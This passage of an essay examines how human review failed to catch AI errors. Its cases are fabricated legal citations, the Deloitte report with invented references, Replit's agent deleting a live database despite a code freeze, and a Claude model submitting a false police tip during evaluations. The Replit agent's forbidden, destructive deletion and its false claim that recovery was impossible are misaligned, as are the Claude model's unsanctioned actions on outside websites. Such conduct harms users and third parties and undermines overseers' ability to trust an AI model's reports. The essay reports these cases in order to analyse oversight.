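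UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put lawyers at about 40% of US cases in June, and Vaquill's October figures put them at 39%. Their share would probably have shrunk if fear of losing their licence were the main cause of the decline, since people who represent themselves have no licence to lose. This is a weak test, because AI use may have grown at different rates in the two groups. Decisions can also come long after a filing (the Delaware brief dated from the previous year), so the autumn figures partly reflect older work.

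Several states want to make the duty to check more explicit. Florida's supreme court amended its rules in May 2026 to require that filings include a statement verifying that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. California and Texas have proposed similar requirements, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Lawyers can't plead ignorance of an explicit rule, but they can still sign the new statement without thinking.

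### How researchers could measure the rate

Researchers have measured how common invented references are in science, because they can examine correct papers as well as faulty ones. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found that about one in 2,828 biomedical papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Some of these invented references may have come from deliberate fraud rather than AI.

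A random sample of court filings would make a similar estimate possible. AI could do some of the checking, but people would have to confirm its findings. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5, now an old model, found 84% of planted citation errors. Judging by its overall score, however, more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

Even a good audit would count faulty filings rather than careless reviews, since a lawyer who checks nothing can still file a document without errors if the draft happened to be correct. To identify careless reviews, researchers would need to know what the lawyer did before signing, or plant errors in the drafts and see whether the lawyer caught them.

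Comparisons between groups are also unreliable without such a sample. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, had collected 100 confirmed or suspected ones by October 2026. About 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% lawyers. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that these figures don't establish which group makes more errors.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

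Two organisations in a row can also miss invented references. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report covered the system that penalises people on benefits who miss their obligations. The Associated Press reported that October that it cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

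Deloitte's staff had the first chance to catch these errors and could have looked up each entry in the reference list before delivery. The department had the same list before publication, and officials who knew the court case might have noticed the false quotation. But the original version did not disclose that Deloitte had used generative AI, so officials had no particular reason to suspect that sources might not exist.

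Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. One clue was a book Rudge had never heard of, attributed to a colleague but outside that colleague's field. Rudge knew the subject and was interested enough to doubt a footnote, and didn't need access to Deloitte's working papers.

Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong, issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of AI, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors, although that seems the most likely explanation. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This may be true, but outside readers cannot easily verify it, because they use the references to judge whether the recommendations have a sound basis.

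Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a personal certification, but no individual at Deloitte had to make a similar one, and the firm paid the refund. People in both settings passed along references that looked right without opening them, which suggests that a missing signature was not the main problem.

### Replit's deleted database

A final review could not have prevented the loss of a database in July 2025, because an AI agent deleted it partway through its work. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without permission. Fortune reported that month that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and as many companies.

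Lemkin could have intervened only before the deletion, and he had already done so by giving the instruction. The agent ran the command without asking him, so he had no chance to refuse and learned of the deletion afterwards. Replit was better placed to prevent it, because it knew that its agent could write to live data and it could have kept that data separate from the development copy. That separation would have protected the data even when the agent ignored an instruction.

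The deletion turned out to be reversible, so this case fits the argument for approving irreversible actions beforehand less well than it seems to. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. Someone who relied on the agent's account would have given up, so a reviewer needs a way to check, without asking the agent, what can still be undone.

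Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change code. Both measures act before damage occurs. So much detail is available because Lemkin described the incident publicly while it was happening, and a customer who quietly restored a backup would have left no public record.

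### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its models had taken on real websites. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little harm, but a more plausible one could have misdirected an investigation. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

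Anthropic's staff could have prevented the model from submitting the tip by denying it access to live websites before it started work. The company did this in October for all its internal evaluations. Once the model had submitted the tip, staff could still have warned the police the same day if someone had noticed.

Anthropic later identified the tip as its model's work, so some record of the action must have survived. Retrospective review could have found it but didn't, possibly because people who run an evaluation mainly look at how well the model did the task, and a form sent to someone else's website need not affect that result. To catch it, Anthropic would have needed an alert for messages to outside organisations, or someone assigned to look for them.

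The police saw the tip much earlier than Anthropic's reviewers did, but lacked the information to recognise what it was. They marked it as spam, which was a sensible response to one worthless message. This meant that the only people who had looked at the tip had no reason to contact Anthropic.

Errors are probably detected late more often than case reports suggest, since an error that nobody detects never becomes a case report. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI failures, describes its records as a snapshot that always covers only a fraction of what happens. The police tip became public because Anthropic searched for unintended actions and published what it found. A company that never searches its agents' logs would have no such incident to disclose, so its lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that its agents or reviewers perform well.
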